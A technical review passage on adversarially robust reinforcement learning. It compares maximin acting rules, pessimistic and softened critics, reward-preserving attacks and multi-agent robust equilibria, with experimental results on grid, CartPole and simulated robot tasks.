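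With ten seeds, the full pessimistic method has a clean return of 3.67, compared with 4.08 for ordinary Q-learning. Under an attacker that tries 32 false observations per step and picks the most harmful, the pessimistic method's return is 1.98 and Q-learning's is −20.75. By the formula from the previous section, the pessimistic agent has a higher average return if at least 2% of episodes involve such an attack. On the small grid, using each agent's own attackers, this threshold is about 80%.

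Venkatesh and colleagues ran all four variants on five of the ten seeds:

| Q-function | Acting rule | Clean | Search attack | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Maximin | 2.85 | 0.82 | −0.07 |
| Pessimistic | Greedy | 4.42 | −15.44 | −15.05 |
| PB-GT | Maximin | 4.41 | 1.86 | 2.26 |
| PB-GT | Greedy | 4.62 | −17.01 | −17.63 |

Here the evidence that the protection comes from the acting rule is much stronger. Maximin beats greedy on all five seeds under both attacks, for both Q-functions. The pessimistic target has no measurable benefit. PB-GT with maximin has the higher average in every column and loses only 0.21 of clean return, so most of the full method's clean loss seems to come from the target. Five seeds are enough to show gaps of about 15 to 20 points between the rules but not to rank the two Q-functions reliably.

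Using the history to rule out positions matters as much as the rule for choosing actions. An agent that applied maximin to the whole ball around each observation, without tracking which positions it could rule out, had a clean return of −0.55 but scored −26.02 under the search attack, lower than ordinary Q-learning.

The mild clean loss may partly reflect the choice of budget. The researchers chose 0.25 after shorter trials in which that budget least reduced the pessimistic Q-function's clean return under the greedy rule. In one of those trials, with three seeds and budgets from 0.25 to 0.5, the full method's clean return was below zero at every budget and fell as low as −21, while ordinary Q-learning's was 4.46.

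### Balancing a pole

The third environment is CartPole, a pole-balancing task that gives 1 point per step, up to 500. The attacker could shift each of the four sensor readings by up to 0.05. Venkatesh and colleagues trained with five seeds and also added the maximin rule to the ordinary network without further training. The search attack again picks the worst of 32 random candidates.

| Q-function | Acting rule | Clean | Random noise | Search attack |
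|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Greedy | 500 | 291 | 300 |
| Ordinary | Maximin | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Pessimistic | Maximin | 500 | 484 | 459 |
| PB-GT | Greedy | 418 | 131 | 134 |

The second row is the clearest evidence in the study that the protection comes from the rule used when acting. A network trained without an attacker keeps the full score under both disturbances when it acts by the maximin rule, and it does at least as well as the network with pessimistic training. Everett and colleagues had found a similar result in their version of CartPole, which ends at 200 points. An attack lowered an ordinary DQN's reward to 105, and their certified maximin rule restored it to 200.

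PB-GT did worse than ordinary Q-learning here even with correct observations. Its comparison with the pessimistic agent is somewhat uneven, because the pessimistic agent's checkpoint was selected for the best clean return, while PB-GT trained for a fixed 40,000 steps.

Maximin does not always beat the greedy rule under stronger attacks on the pole sensors. Against the most harmful of nine constant errors, the ordinary network scores 429 with maximin and 179 with the greedy rule. When the budget doubles to 0.10, the scores fall to 140 and 11. But when the attack picks the worst of the nine errors afresh at each step, the greedy agent scores 500 at this budget and the maximin agent 191. These last results rest on two seeds. The researchers did not record clean returns at the larger budgets, so the lack of a clean loss on CartPole is established only at 0.05.

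We can learn little about this task from learned attackers. On four of the five seeds, one kind, which received the negative of the agent's reward, never ended an episode while training against the pessimistic agent. It could have failed because the agent was robust or because the attacker was badly trained.

The results for CartPole and the continuous grid also depend on exact knowledge of the environment's dynamics, which guarantees that the box contains the true state. When Venkatesh and colleagues used a learned particle filter on CartPole instead, the maximin agent's clean return was 132. The same weights scored 334 with the greedy rule, and ordinary Q-learning scored 499. They consider this a failed implementation, so it isn't a fair test of Sun and Zheng's BP-DQN, which uses a learned filter successfully on its own map. But it suggests that the maximin rule can substantially lower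 returns when the set of candidate states is wrong.

### What the search costs

Venkatesh and colleagues timed each decision, including the belief update:

| Environment | Greedy | Maximin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid | 0.0080 ms | 0.0548 ms | 6.8 |
| Continuous grid | 0.0352 ms | 0.0810 ms | 2.3 |
| CartPole | 0.0337 ms | 1.14 ms | 34 |

The ratios apply only to these searches. On CartPole, the agent passes a four-dimensional box through the equations of motion and checks 16 points in it. Even so, the search takes only about a millisecond, and the simulation allows 20 milliseconds between decisions.

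This kind of lattice grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, so larger problems are harder. With two points per coordinate, it has 16 points in four dimensions and 131,072 in seventeen. Everett and colleagues avoid the lattice by using linear lower bounds. Their rule took 0.68 milliseconds per decision on CartPole, compared with 0.24 for the plain network, and 1.85 milliseconds in the collision task, compared with 0.30. The time grows in proportion to the size of the network, but their agent doesn't keep a belief set.

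### Agents that act without a maximin step

Training can still protect an agent that acts greedily in some tasks. Venkatesh and colleagues did not test WocaR-DQN, whose worst-attack critic learns from a different minimum, or CAR-DQN, which has no pessimistic target. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, a greedy DQN that minimised its average error scored 21 in Pong without an attack and −21 under one. When it minimised its largest error within the ball, it scored 21 in both cases. In Freeway, the same change raised the score under attack from 0 to 33.2. These results probably differ from those of Venkatesh and colleagues because of the tasks, since slight pixel noise rarely changes which action is best, while an error in a reported position easily can.

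Actor-critic methods differ even more from what the experiment tested. The actor usually doesn't search over possible true states when it acts, so any protection has to come from training. The same 2025 paper tested three such agents on simulated robots. The table gives each agent's clean return and its lowest return across six attacks. CAR-PPO is the PPO counterpart of CAR-DQN.

| Robot | Plain PPO | WocaR-PPO | CAR-PPO |
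|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 / 79 | 3629 / 1171 | 3711 / 1652 |
| Walker | 4622 / 336 | 4226 / 1064 | 4755 / 4303 |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 / −213 | 4723 / 2270 | 5053 / 4860 |
| Ant | 5381 / −3107 | 4069 / 1830 | 5029 / 3099 |

Both robust methods keep far more reward under attack than plain PPO, so training can protect an actor. WocaR-PPO combines a pessimistic critic with a smoothness penalty, and these figures don't show how much each contributes. CAR-PPO does better than WocaR-PPO without a pessimistic critic, but it needs careful tuning. On Walker, other values of a single coefficient reduced its lowest return from 4303 to 1362 or less.

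*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) describes another method in which pessimism can work only through training. The critic's target assumes an attacker who chooses a probability distribution over the false observations in the ball and is penalized for deviating from a uniform one. As the penalty is reduced, the attacker goes from being close to random noise to approaching the worst case. For a fixed policy, the attacker's value function is the agent's with the sign reversed, so one critic can serve both agent and attacker, and no attacker has to learn by acting in the environment. The trained actor responds directly to the altered observation, and replacing its acting rule, as Venkatesh and colleagues did with their Q-functions, would mean building a different agent.

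Such an agent is possible when the actions are discrete. Everett and colleagues suggest finding each action's lowest actor score across the candidate states, then taking the action for which that score is highest. The scores measure how strongly the actor prefers an action, not how much reward would follow, so the chosen action may not be the safest. Motor torques are continuous, so there is no short list of actions to compare. Sun and Zheng left extending their method to policy-based learning for later work.

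## Ways to soften the worst case

A worst-case critic usually assumes that every observation is the most damaging one possible, that the attacker has its full budget everywhere, that the agent must commit to one policy in advance, and that only the lowest value counts. A designer can relax any of these assumptions to recover some return in attack-free conditions, but each change weakens a guarantee.

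### Giving the worst observation only part of the weight

Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, mix the worst observation with the rest of the ball. Let V(s', ŝ) be the value of acting on the observation ŝ when the true state is s', which is the average of Q(s', a') over the actions the policy might take after seeing ŝ. With a weight κ between 0 and 1, the operator is

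(TQ)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s' | s, a) [ κ min V(s', ŝ) + (1 − κ) avg V(s', ŝ) ]

The minimum and the average are both over the observations ŝ in B(s'). The full version adds a bonus for keeping the actions random.

Suppose again that the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the three actions in the next state are worth 10, 7 and −20. If 70% of the ball leads the agent to the first action, 20% to the second and 10% to the third, the average is 6.4. The targets are:

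- κ = 0: 1 + 0.9 × 6.4 = 6.76
- κ = 0.5: 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × −20 + 0.5 × 6.4) = −5.12
- κ = 1: 1 + 0.9 × −20 = −17

The last is the worst-attack target described earlier. WocaR instead uses the weight κ_wst to blend an ordinary critic with a fully pessimistic one.

For a fixed policy, the operator is still a contraction, by nearly the same argument as for the worst-attack operator. If two estimates of Q differ by at most d, so do their minima and their averages. The expression in brackets therefore differs by at most κd + (1 − κ)d = d, and multiplying by the discount factor reduces this bound to γd.

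The solution is the policy's value when an attacker strikes each step with probability κ and random noise disturbs the other steps. A fixed κ below 1 therefore removes the assumption of constant attacks, but the critic no longer gives a lower bound on the policy's value under the worst attack. An attacker that can save its strikes for the most vulnerable moments may do more harm than the critic predicts, even if it strikes no more often.

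### Taking into account how common the bad observations are

The weight κ applies to the worst observation however rare it is. The same 2024 paper has a second operator, which replaces the expression in brackets with

−λ log avg exp(−V(s', ŝ) / λ)

The temperature λ is the strength of the penalty on the attacker from the previous section, so the target is close to the average when λ is large and close to the minimum when λ is small. In the example above, the target is 6.38 for λ = 100, 0.18 for λ = 10 and −12.86 for λ = 2.

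Now suppose only 0.1% of the ball leads to the third action and 79.9% leads to the first. The target is still −3.78 with κ = 0.5, but it rises from 0.18 to 9.23 with λ = 10. This operator is also a contraction, because adding d to every Q-value adds d to the result, and raising a Q-value never lowers it.

The method also works when the noise has no fixed limit. Nakanishi and colleagues used it with Gaussian noise and estimated the average from 64 random samples. They trained agents with λ = 4 at the end of training, then attacked them at many values of λ. The agents held up well against attackers with λ of 4 or more. But on Hopper, they did worse than agents trained with a smoothness penalty against harder attackers, with λ between 0 and 1. Training against a soft attacker doesn't guarantee robustness to a harder one.

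### Results for the softened critics

Both operators extend soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method, which means it can learn from transitions that older versions of the policy collected. Nakanishi and colleagues (2025) call the version with κ VALT-EPS and the version with λ VALT-SOFT. The table gives each agent's clean return, then its lowest return across eight attacks. Robust-SAC uses only a smoothness penalty, and SAC-PPO trains against a learned attacker.

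| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAC | 10,985 / −51 | 3199 / 2979 | 5866 / 337 | 6583 / −1953 |
| Robust-SAC | 6350 / 2026 | 3237 / 2947 | 5840 / 5180 | 6790 / 68 |
| SAC-PPO | 7487 / 1823 | 3359 / 3198 | 3493 / 1343 | 6351 / −354 |
| VALT-EPS | 6027 / 4647 | 3297 / 3212 | 5901 / 3442 | 6332 / 1487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 5881 / 3584 | 3228 / 2986 | 5604 / 4981 | 6719 / 2757 |
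| WocaR-PPO | 4388 / 1566 | 3689 / 1575 | 4579 / 3791 | 5501 / −637 |

During training, κ rose from 0 to 1, so VALT-EPS ended with a full minimum. In the 2024 experiments, κ rose to 0.8 or 1. These results therefore don't show what a fixed, intermediate κ would achieve. The softening mainly lets the agent learn the task before it faces the worst case.

On Ant, VALT-SOFT has a higher average return than plain SAC both with and without attacks, although its returns under the strongest attack vary widely between episodes. On HalfCheetah, both softened methods lose about 45% of the clean return. By the break-even formula, VALT-EPS is worth using there only if more than half of the episodes involve a severe attack. Even with full-size random noise, plain SAC returns 6411 on HalfCheetah and VALT-EPS returns 5900. On Ant, the same kind of noise reduces plain SAC to 996, while VALT-SOFT still returns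 6552.

The designer can also limit how often the attacker interferes while the agent collects its training data. Nakanishi and colleagues varied this share for VALT-SOFT on HalfCheetah, without the smoothness penalty:

| Attacked share of training data | Clean return | Lowest attacked return | Break-even against plain SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9083 | 1290 | 59% |
| 50% | 7782 | 2660 | 54% |
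| 100% | 6100 | 3329 | 59% |

With fewer attacks in the data, the agent earns a higher clean return but is less protected. The break-even share hardly changes, so adjusting the number of attacks shifts the balance between the two without improving the trade-off much.

A gradual start seems to help more. On Ant, with attacks throughout the data, training at λ = 4 got stuck at a poor policy on three of eight seeds. Lowering λ from 1000 to 4 during training made learning stable on all eight. For the seed with middling performance, it also raised the clean return from 6069 to 6420 and the lowest return under attack from 2908 to 3022. This fits the earlier finding that training against the strongest attacker can get stuck at a cautious but poor policy.

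### A critic can be too pessimistic for its actor

The 2025 experiments also show that the actor's updates should include the attacker when the critic's do. When Nakanishi and colleagues removed it from only the actor's updates, VALT-EPS's clean return on Ant fell from 6251 to 3. They suggest that the value estimates fell too far because the critic's updates kept assuming harder attacks, which the actor never learned to handle.

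Their attempt to combine WocaR with SAC failed in a similar way. The combined method learned two small control tasks, but its performance broke down on all four robots as the attack budget grew. Tighter bounds on the reachable actions didn't prevent this, so loose bounds were probably not the main cause.

Removing the attacker only from the critic's updates hurt performance less. With the smoothness penalty, VALT-SOFT's clean return on Ant changed little, from 6719 to 6590, but its lowest return under attack fell from 2757 to 1398. A pessimistic critic can therefore add protection with almost no loss of clean return if the actor also trains on altered observations.

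The softened critics also take longer to train than plain SAC. On HalfCheetah, plain SAC took 4.2 hours, VALT-EPS 9.7 and VALT-SOFT 10.1. SAC-PPO took 13.5 hours and used six times as many environment steps as the others.

### Attacks that leave the task solvable

A fixed budget treats all states alike. On a wide road, a large position error may do no harm, while on a narrow bridge the same error can make the crossing impossible. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* proposes adjusting the attacker's strength to the state. An attack is allowed only if an agent that responded to it as well as possible could still earn at least

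(1 − α) × worst value + α × clean value

The clean value is the most the agent could earn without an attack, and the worst value is the most it could earn against the strongest attacker within the full budget. If these are 100 and 20, and α is 0.6, an attack is allowed only if the agent can still earn at least 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 100 = 68. Setting α = 0 allows every attack within the budget, while α = 1 allows only harmless ones.

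The choice of α also determines when the agent should switch to a safer route. Apart from a correction that vanishes as the budget shrinks, it should switch if

gain in the worst case > α / (1 − α) × clean loss.

In the earlier example, going right instead of left loses 8 in state 1 and gains 52 in state 3. If we treat these as the clean loss and the worst-case gain, going right, the safer action, scores higher when α is below 52/60, or about 0.87. Equivalently, 1 − α must exceed the break-even share of 13%. The weight 1 − α therefore acts as an assumed attack frequency, which is 40% when α = 0.6.

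The full attack budget still matters when the attacker is limited. If the strongest attack could reduce every state and action to the same minimum value, the values under the limited attacker would be a rescaled copy of the values without an attack. The agent would learn to recover from errors but would have no reason to choose a safer route.

The exact values are unavailable in a deep network, so the algorithm estimates them with critics that take the attack radius as an extra input.

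1. One critic estimates the return of a slightly older copy of the policy if the attack radius stays constant. This gives approximate clean and worst values.
2. Another critic estimates the return if the attacker uses a given radius now and reward-preserving attacks afterwards.
3. In each state, the algorithm checks 40 radii, each 25% smaller than the last, and finds the largest that leaves enough reward.
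4. It draws the actual radius from an exponential distribution with 99% of its mass below this limit, so the average attack has only about 22% of the permitted radius.
5. The attacker shifts the observation in the direction that most reduces the ordinary critic's estimate, and the agent acts on the result.
6. The actor and the critics learn from the new transitions, and the older copy of the policy moves towards the current one.

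Training started from a SAC agent that could already control HalfCheetah and ran for another 30 million steps. The agents were trained against reward-preserving attacks, attacks of a fixed radius, or attacks with radii drawn uniformly at random. Agents trained at one fixed radius did well near that radius but much less well against weaker or stronger attacks. Random radii gave broader protection. Under the main attack, the agent trained on reward-preserving attacks with α = 0.6 beat the random-radius agents at every strength tested, and it also had a higher clean return. Values of α from 0.3 to 0.7 all worked well.

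Under other attacks, agents trained for one attack strength sometimes did slightly better at that strength. The evidence comes from one robot and three seeds. The tests used gradient-based and random-direction attacks but no learned attackers such as SA-RL or PA-AD, so the agents' worst-attack values may be much lower. The method also gives no guarantee against full-strength attacks in critical states, because it weakens attacks there during training.

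### Choosing among several policies

The methods above produce a single policy that is equally cautious whether or not anyone attacks. In *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, Liu and colleagues (2024) train a small set of policies and let the agent choose among them after deployment. They look for non-dominated policies, which roughly means that no other policy does at least as well against every attacker and better against some.

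In the HalfCheetah results, for example, plain SAC has the highest clean return and VALT-EPS has the highest return under attack. Robust-SAC is worse in both conditions than the VALT-SOFT agent with half of its data attacked, which earned 7782 without an attack and at least 2660 under one. Judging by these two returns alone, there would be no reason to keep Robust-SAC in the set.

At test time, the agent can use a bandit algorithm to choose among the policies, gradually favouring those that have received more reward. The aim is to do almost as well over many episodes as the best single policy in the set. With a small set, the average shortfall per episode shrinks as the number of episodes grows. Liu and colleagues prove that this is not achievable in general when the comparison includes every policy in a continuous class, so they reduce the set before deployment.

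This approach suits a designer who doesn't know how common attacks will be. However, the agent must be able to observe its rewards after deployment and have enough episodes to learn from them. The guarantee covers total reward over many episodes, so any one episode can still go badly. An attacker could wait to strike until the agent has settled on a fragile policy. Adapting later also doesn't help if a single failure destroys the robot.

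### Using the maximin rule only when it is needed

A designer can also let the agent switch between acting rules within an episode. For instance, the agent could use the maximin rule only when its belief set is large or when its best actions are close in value, and act greedily otherwise. Some switching happens automatically because, as Venkatesh and colleagues note, the maximin rule is the same as the greedy rule when the belief set contains only one state.

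Neither trigger is a reliable sign of danger. On their small grid, belief sets were larger without an attack than under one, so a rule based on size would make the agent more cautious when its observations are correct. The gap between the best actions can also mislead. In the example with left, right and wait, left is ahead by 8 in state 1 and by 6 in state 2, but left is disastrous in state 3.

A better trigger may be a difference in the best action between candidate states. If one action is best in all of them, the maximin rule picks it too. If the best action differs, the agent could override the greedy action only when that action's lowest value is more than some threshold c below the maximin action's lowest value. In the example the difference is 52, so the agent would go right for any c below 52.

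This rule limits the loss in the lowest value to c at each step, but small losses can add up over an episode. It also saves little computation, because the agent must still search the candidates. And it might not stop the endless loops on the small grid, because a threshold high enough to permit the step towards the gold could also permit steps that really lead into the bomb.

### Minimising regret

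The maximin rule can also give too much weight to a state where nothing the agent does makes much difference. Suppose state 3 is now hopeless:

| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 9 | −60 | −60 | 1 |
| Right | 2 | 3 | −60 | −60 | 8 |
| Wait | 1 | 1 | −59 | −59 | 9 |

Under the maximin rule, the agent waits, which saves one point in state 3 and gives up 9 in state 1. Regret is the difference between the value of the chosen action and that of the best action in the same state. Going left has the lowest maximum regret, so an agent that minimises maximum regret chooses it. In the original example, the agent goes right under both rules.

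In *Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Belaire and colleagues (2023) train agents to minimise the largest regret over the states near the observation. Their criterion works with both value-based and policy-based methods. The chosen action's worst-case value can fall below the maximin value, which is the highest worst-case value available, but by at most that action's largest regret.

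That limit depends on accurate values for what happens next. In the circle of three states from the first section, each mistake has a regret of only 1, but an attacker that causes a mistake at every step removes the entire return of 100. So regret must include the effect of later attacks, which makes it harder to estimate.

### Certified bounds for cautious agents

Another criterion puts extra weight on bad outcomes without looking only at the worst. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, evaluate a policy's total reward X by

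(1/β) log E[exp(βX)],

where E is the average over possible outcomes and β is negative for a cautious agent. For β close to 0, this is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance. It has the same form as the soft operator above, with β = −1/λ, but it applies to the total reward of an episode rather than to the possible observations at one step.

Suppose going left earns a reward of 10 with probability 90% and −50 with probability 10%, while going right always earns 2. An agent that maximizes the average reward goes left, which is worth 4 on average. With β = −0.02, left is worth −0.4, and with β = −0.1 it is worth about −27, so the agent goes right in both cases. As β becomes more negative, the value of left approaches −50, the value the maximin rule assigns it.

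Li and colleagues compute a certified lower bound on the policy's score under any attack within the budget. They add Gaussian noise to each observation before the agent acts, so a small shift by an attacker changes the agent's action probabilities only gradually. To make the problem solvable, they replace the possible attacks with a larger set of probability distributions. The bound remains valid, but it may be well below the lowest score a real attack could cause.

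The budget here covers the whole episode, so the attacker can't use its full strength at every step. If the total is 1, measured by Euclidean distance, an attacker that spreads it evenly over 100 steps can shift each observation by only 0.1. The usual attacks on HalfCheetah can change each of 17 readings by 0.15 at every one of 1000 steps, for a total of about 20 by the same measure. A certificate for a small total budget therefore guarantees little against those attacks.

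The experiments covered standard control tasks and a machine-replacement problem. Agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds than agents trained for average performance, especially at larger budgets. But as training put more weight on bad outcomes, the bounds first rose and then fell, whether or not the final evaluation was risk-averse. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to overly conservative policies. Too much caution in training can therefore lower the certified bounds it is meant to raise, and the best β for training need not match the designer's own attitude to risk.

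### Matching the remedy to the cause

The right remedy depends on why the agent is too cautious:

| Cause of the caution | Remedy | What the designer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The critic expects an attack at every step | Fixed κ below 1 | A lower bound on the worst-attack value |
| One rare observation dominates the target | Temperature λ | Protection against attackers harder than λ assumes |
| Training gets stuck at a poor, safe policy | Raising κ or lowering λ gradually | Nothing in principle, since training can end with the full minimum |
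| The budget is too large in critical states | Reward-preserving attacks | Protection against full-strength attacks there |
| The frequency of attacks is unknown | Choosing among several policies | A guarantee for each single episode |
| The maximin rule acts on harmless doubts | Switching acting rules | Some worst-case value at each step |
| A hopeless state decides the action | Minimising regret | The highest possible floor |
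| Unlikely bad outcomes count too much | Risk-sensitive return with a moderate β | Full priority for the worst outcome |

None of these remedies tightens loose bounds on a network's outputs or helps an agent whose perturbation set contains the wrong errors.

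## Building worst-case critics for several agents

When several agents learn together, each depends on what the others do, and the others may also be acting on false observations. Researchers have extended worst-case critics to this setting, but the main papers disagree about whether the problem always has a solution.

### What a false observation does in a team

Each agent has its own observation, so an attacker can mislead one agent without changing what the others observe. Suppose two agents earn a reward only if they pick the same action, and both choose according to the state they observe. An attacker who shows them different states may make them pick different actions and lose the reward. The number of possible attacks also grows exponentially with the number of agents. If an attacker can report any of five positions to each agent, there are 5³ = 125 possible combinations of reports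 for three agents.

One agent's error also affects the others. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty*, He, Han and colleagues (2023) describe two agents whose paths cross. One misjudges the other's position and takes a straight line that looks safe, and they collide. Both receive the penalty, although only one had a wrong observation. In *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, Han, Su and colleagues (2022) give an example in which a group of agents has to cover a set of landmarks. False observations send them the wrong way, so one landmark stays uncovered and the whole group receives less reward.

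Agents that learn together face a further difficulty, even with perfect sensors. While one agent learns, its partners' policies change too, so the environment it faces keeps changing and an action that worked earlier in training may stop working.

### Central critics

The usual remedy is a central critic, which receives information about all the agents. The best-known example is multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG), which Lowe and colleagues introduced in 2017. Agent i's actor chooses an action from its own observation oᵢ. Its critic, Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N), receives the observations x and actions of all N agents and learns from the target

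rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(x', a'₁, …, a'_N),

where each next action comes from that agent's actor. Once the critic knows every action, the probabilities of the next state no longer depend on how the partners' policies have changed. The partners' later actions still do, so the critic has to keep learning.

This arrangement suits state uncertainty well. In a simulator, the critic can receive the true state while each actor receives only its own altered observation. The critic then learns the value of a combination of actions in the true state, and the actors learn how to act on unreliable information. Once deployed, however, no actor has access to the true state or to its partners' observations.

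### A minimum over the other agents' actions

An early worst-case version of MADDPG guards against partners instead of sensors. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, wanted agents that still do well when opponents change their strategy after training. Their method, M3DDPG, changes the critic's target to

rᵢ + γ min Qᵢ(x', a'₁, …, a'_N).

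The minimum is over the actions of every agent except i, whose action still comes from its actor. The actor's update uses the same minimum, so the agent improves its action against the worst the others could do at that moment. Each agent therefore treats all the others, including its teammates, as opponents.

Finding this minimum exactly is too slow when actions are continuous. Li and colleagues therefore start from the actions the other agents would normally take and move each one a single step in the direction that lowers Qᵢ:

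âⱼ = aⱼ − α × (slope of Qᵢ with respect to aⱼ)

Suppose Qᵢ rises by 4 for each unit increase in a partner's action, and α is 0.1. The step lowers that action by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, which reduces Qᵢ by about 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. With α = 0 the method is ordinary MADDPG. A very small α adds little robustness, but if α is too large, the straight-line approximation becomes inaccurate and the agent may fail to learn.

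M3DDPG may give some indirect protection against sensor errors, because a partner with a false observation can act much like a hostile one. But the size of the step depends on α and the slope, not on the actions that a false observation could trigger. The agent also never trains on false observations of its own, so it isn't prepared for them.

### One attacker for each agent

He and colleagues put the attackers back between the environment and the agents. Their model, the Markov game with state perturbation adversaries, gives every agent its own attacker. Each step runs as follows:

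1. The environment is in the true joint state s, which every attacker knows.
2. Attacker i draws an action bᵢ from its policy ρᵢ(· | s).
3. A fixed perturbation function f turns this into the observation s̃ᵢ = f(s, bᵢ), which must lie within ε of s.
4. Agent i draws its action from πᵢ(· | s̃ᵢ).
5. Each agent i receives its reward rᵢ, attacker i receives −rᵢ, and the environment moves on.

The budgets can differ between agents, for instance if one robot has better sensors. With a single agent, the model reduces to the one in the first section.

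The maximin approach of raising the lowest possible return works for one agent or for a team with a shared reward. Agents with different rewards have no single return to maximise, so He and colleagues look for a robust equilibrium instead. This is a set of policies for all agents and attackers from which none of them can gain by changing its own policy alone. If vᵢ is agent i's value, then from every starting state

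vᵢ(attacker i deviates) ≥ vᵢ(nobody deviates) ≥ vᵢ(agent i deviates).

They illustrate this with a game for two players and two states. In one state the players earn 1 for choosing the same action, and in the other they earn 1 for choosing different ones. The state changes whenever they earn a reward. With correct observations and γ = 0.99, the players can earn 100. In a robust equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal probability, which earns them 50. The attackers have no influence, and neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, because any action has an even chance of matching the other player's random choice.

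He and colleagues state that a robust equilibrium exists if γ is below 1 and the following conditions hold:

- Rewards are bounded.
- The sets of states, actions and attacker actions are finite.
- The rewards and transition probabilities do not change over time.
- In each true state, every attacker action produces a different observation, and together these actions produce every permitted one.
- All agents share one reward.

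The last condition rules out agents with different rewards, which were the reason for choosing an equilibrium. A team with a shared reward could also use maximin.

### Q-learning with an equilibrium in the target

Robust multi-agent Q-learning (RMAQ) keeps a table for each agent with an entry for every combination of a state s, the agents' actions a and the attackers' actions b. After each step, it updates

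qᵢ(s, a, b) ← (1 − α) qᵢ(s, a, b) + α [ rᵢ + γ Σ π(a' | s̃') ρ(b' | s') qᵢ(s', a', b') ].

The sum runs over all next actions a' and b', and α is now the learning rate. The algorithm gets π and ρ by finding an equilibrium of a game for the next state, in which agent i's payoff is its current qᵢ and attacker i's is −qᵢ. The target has no separate minimum because the attackers already minimise within this game.

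The convergence theorem requires that training visit every combination of state and actions infinitely often, that the squares of the learning rates have a finite sum, and that the game have an equilibrium at every update. The paper does not list another condition that such proofs normally require, which is that the learning rates themselves add up to infinity. Without it, the updates could shrink too fast to reach the right values.

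The conditions also don't specify which equilibrium to use when a game has several, and the choice can affect the target. For example, if two players earn 1 for matching, "both choose the first action", "both choose the second" and "both flip a coin" are all equilibria, worth 1, 1 and 0.5 for that step. In the two-player game, the learned values still settled very close to 50.

The tables grow quickly. Three agents on a five-by-five grid have 25³ = 15,625 joint states. With five moves per agent and five reports per attacker, there are also 15,625 action combinations, so the three tables hold about 732 million entries. If attackers change only the observations, b makes no difference once the agents' actions are fixed, and leaving it out would reduce the total to about 5.9 million. Solving a game at every update is also computationally hard, and He and colleagues don't expect RMAQ to work for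 very large problems.

### The actor-critic version

For larger problems, robust multi-agent actor-critic (RMAAC) replaces the tables with networks. Each agent has an actor, each attacker has a policy network, and the critic estimates qᵢ(s, a, b) for the current policies of both. Agent i adjusts its actor in the direction

average of qᵢ(s, a, b) × ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | s̃ᵢ),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the actor's parameters. This makes an action more likely, given the altered observation, if it turned out well in the true state. The attacker uses the same critic but moves its own parameters so as to lower the value. The minimum therefore enters through the attacker's update. The critic becomes pessimistic only because it evaluates the agents while the attackers are at work.

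The formula for the attacker's gradient has two terms. One makes harmful attacker actions more likely, and the other tracks how a small change in the observation affects the agent's choice. An attacker that draws its action at random should need only the first term, and one that outputs a fixed shift should need only the second. The printed formula adds the two, which appears to count the same effect twice.

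RMAAC can also give each actor its last few observations instead of only the latest. This lets an agent detect inconsistent observations, but unlike a belief set, it does not guarantee that the agent still considers the true state possible.

### When no policy is best from every state

Han and colleagues study nearly the same problem as the other paper and call it a state-adversarial Markov game. All agents share a reward, and each has an attacker that picks the agent's observation directly from a permitted set that includes the true state. As with a single agent, a strongest joint attack exists if the agents' policies are fixed.

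The best joint policy for the agents is harder to pin down. In two small games from the paper, the attackers can report either of two states as the other. The team earns 1 for choosing the same action in state 1 and for choosing different actions in state 2. In the first game, choosing the same action changes the state and choosing different ones does not. In the second, the same action always leads to state 1 and different actions always lead to state 2. With γ = 0.99, the worst-attack values are:

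| Joint policy | First game, from state 1 | First game, from state 2 | Second game, from state 1 | Second game, from state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice for the observed state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the same action | 50.25 | 49.75 | 100 | 99 |
| Always different actions | 0 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Each agent flips a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Han and colleagues use the first game to show that a joint policy that is best from every state may not exist. The agents can earn 100 from state 2 only by always choosing different actions, but doing so earns nothing from state 1. The same conflict arises in the circle of three states.

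They use the second game to argue that a robust equilibrium need not exist either, but this game has one. They reason that an equilibrium for state 1 requires the agents always to match, one for state 2 requires them never to match, and no policy can do both. However, the coin flips in the last row meet their definition from both states, because neither agent can gain alone against a partner who flips a coin, and the attackers can't affect agents that ignore their observations. This equilibrium is a poor one. The team would earn at least 99 from either state, instead of 50, if the agents agreed always to choose the same action, but an equilibrium only rules out gains from one agent changing alone.

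### How the two existence results fit together

One paper states that an equilibrium exists under certain conditions, and the other that it does not always exist. Han and colleagues reconcile these claims by describing the first result as limited to attackers whose policy is a bijection, meaning that no two true states lead to the same observation. They also prove that if such a policy is fixed, the game is equivalent to an ordinary Markov game. The attacker has only relabelled the states, and the agents can learn the new labels.

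However, the condition that He and colleagues actually impose is weaker. It requires only that different attacker actions produce different observations in the same true state, so an attacker can still make two true states look alike. In their two-player game, an attacker can leave the first state unchanged and report the second as the first. The agent then observes the same thing in both states, even though the condition holds.

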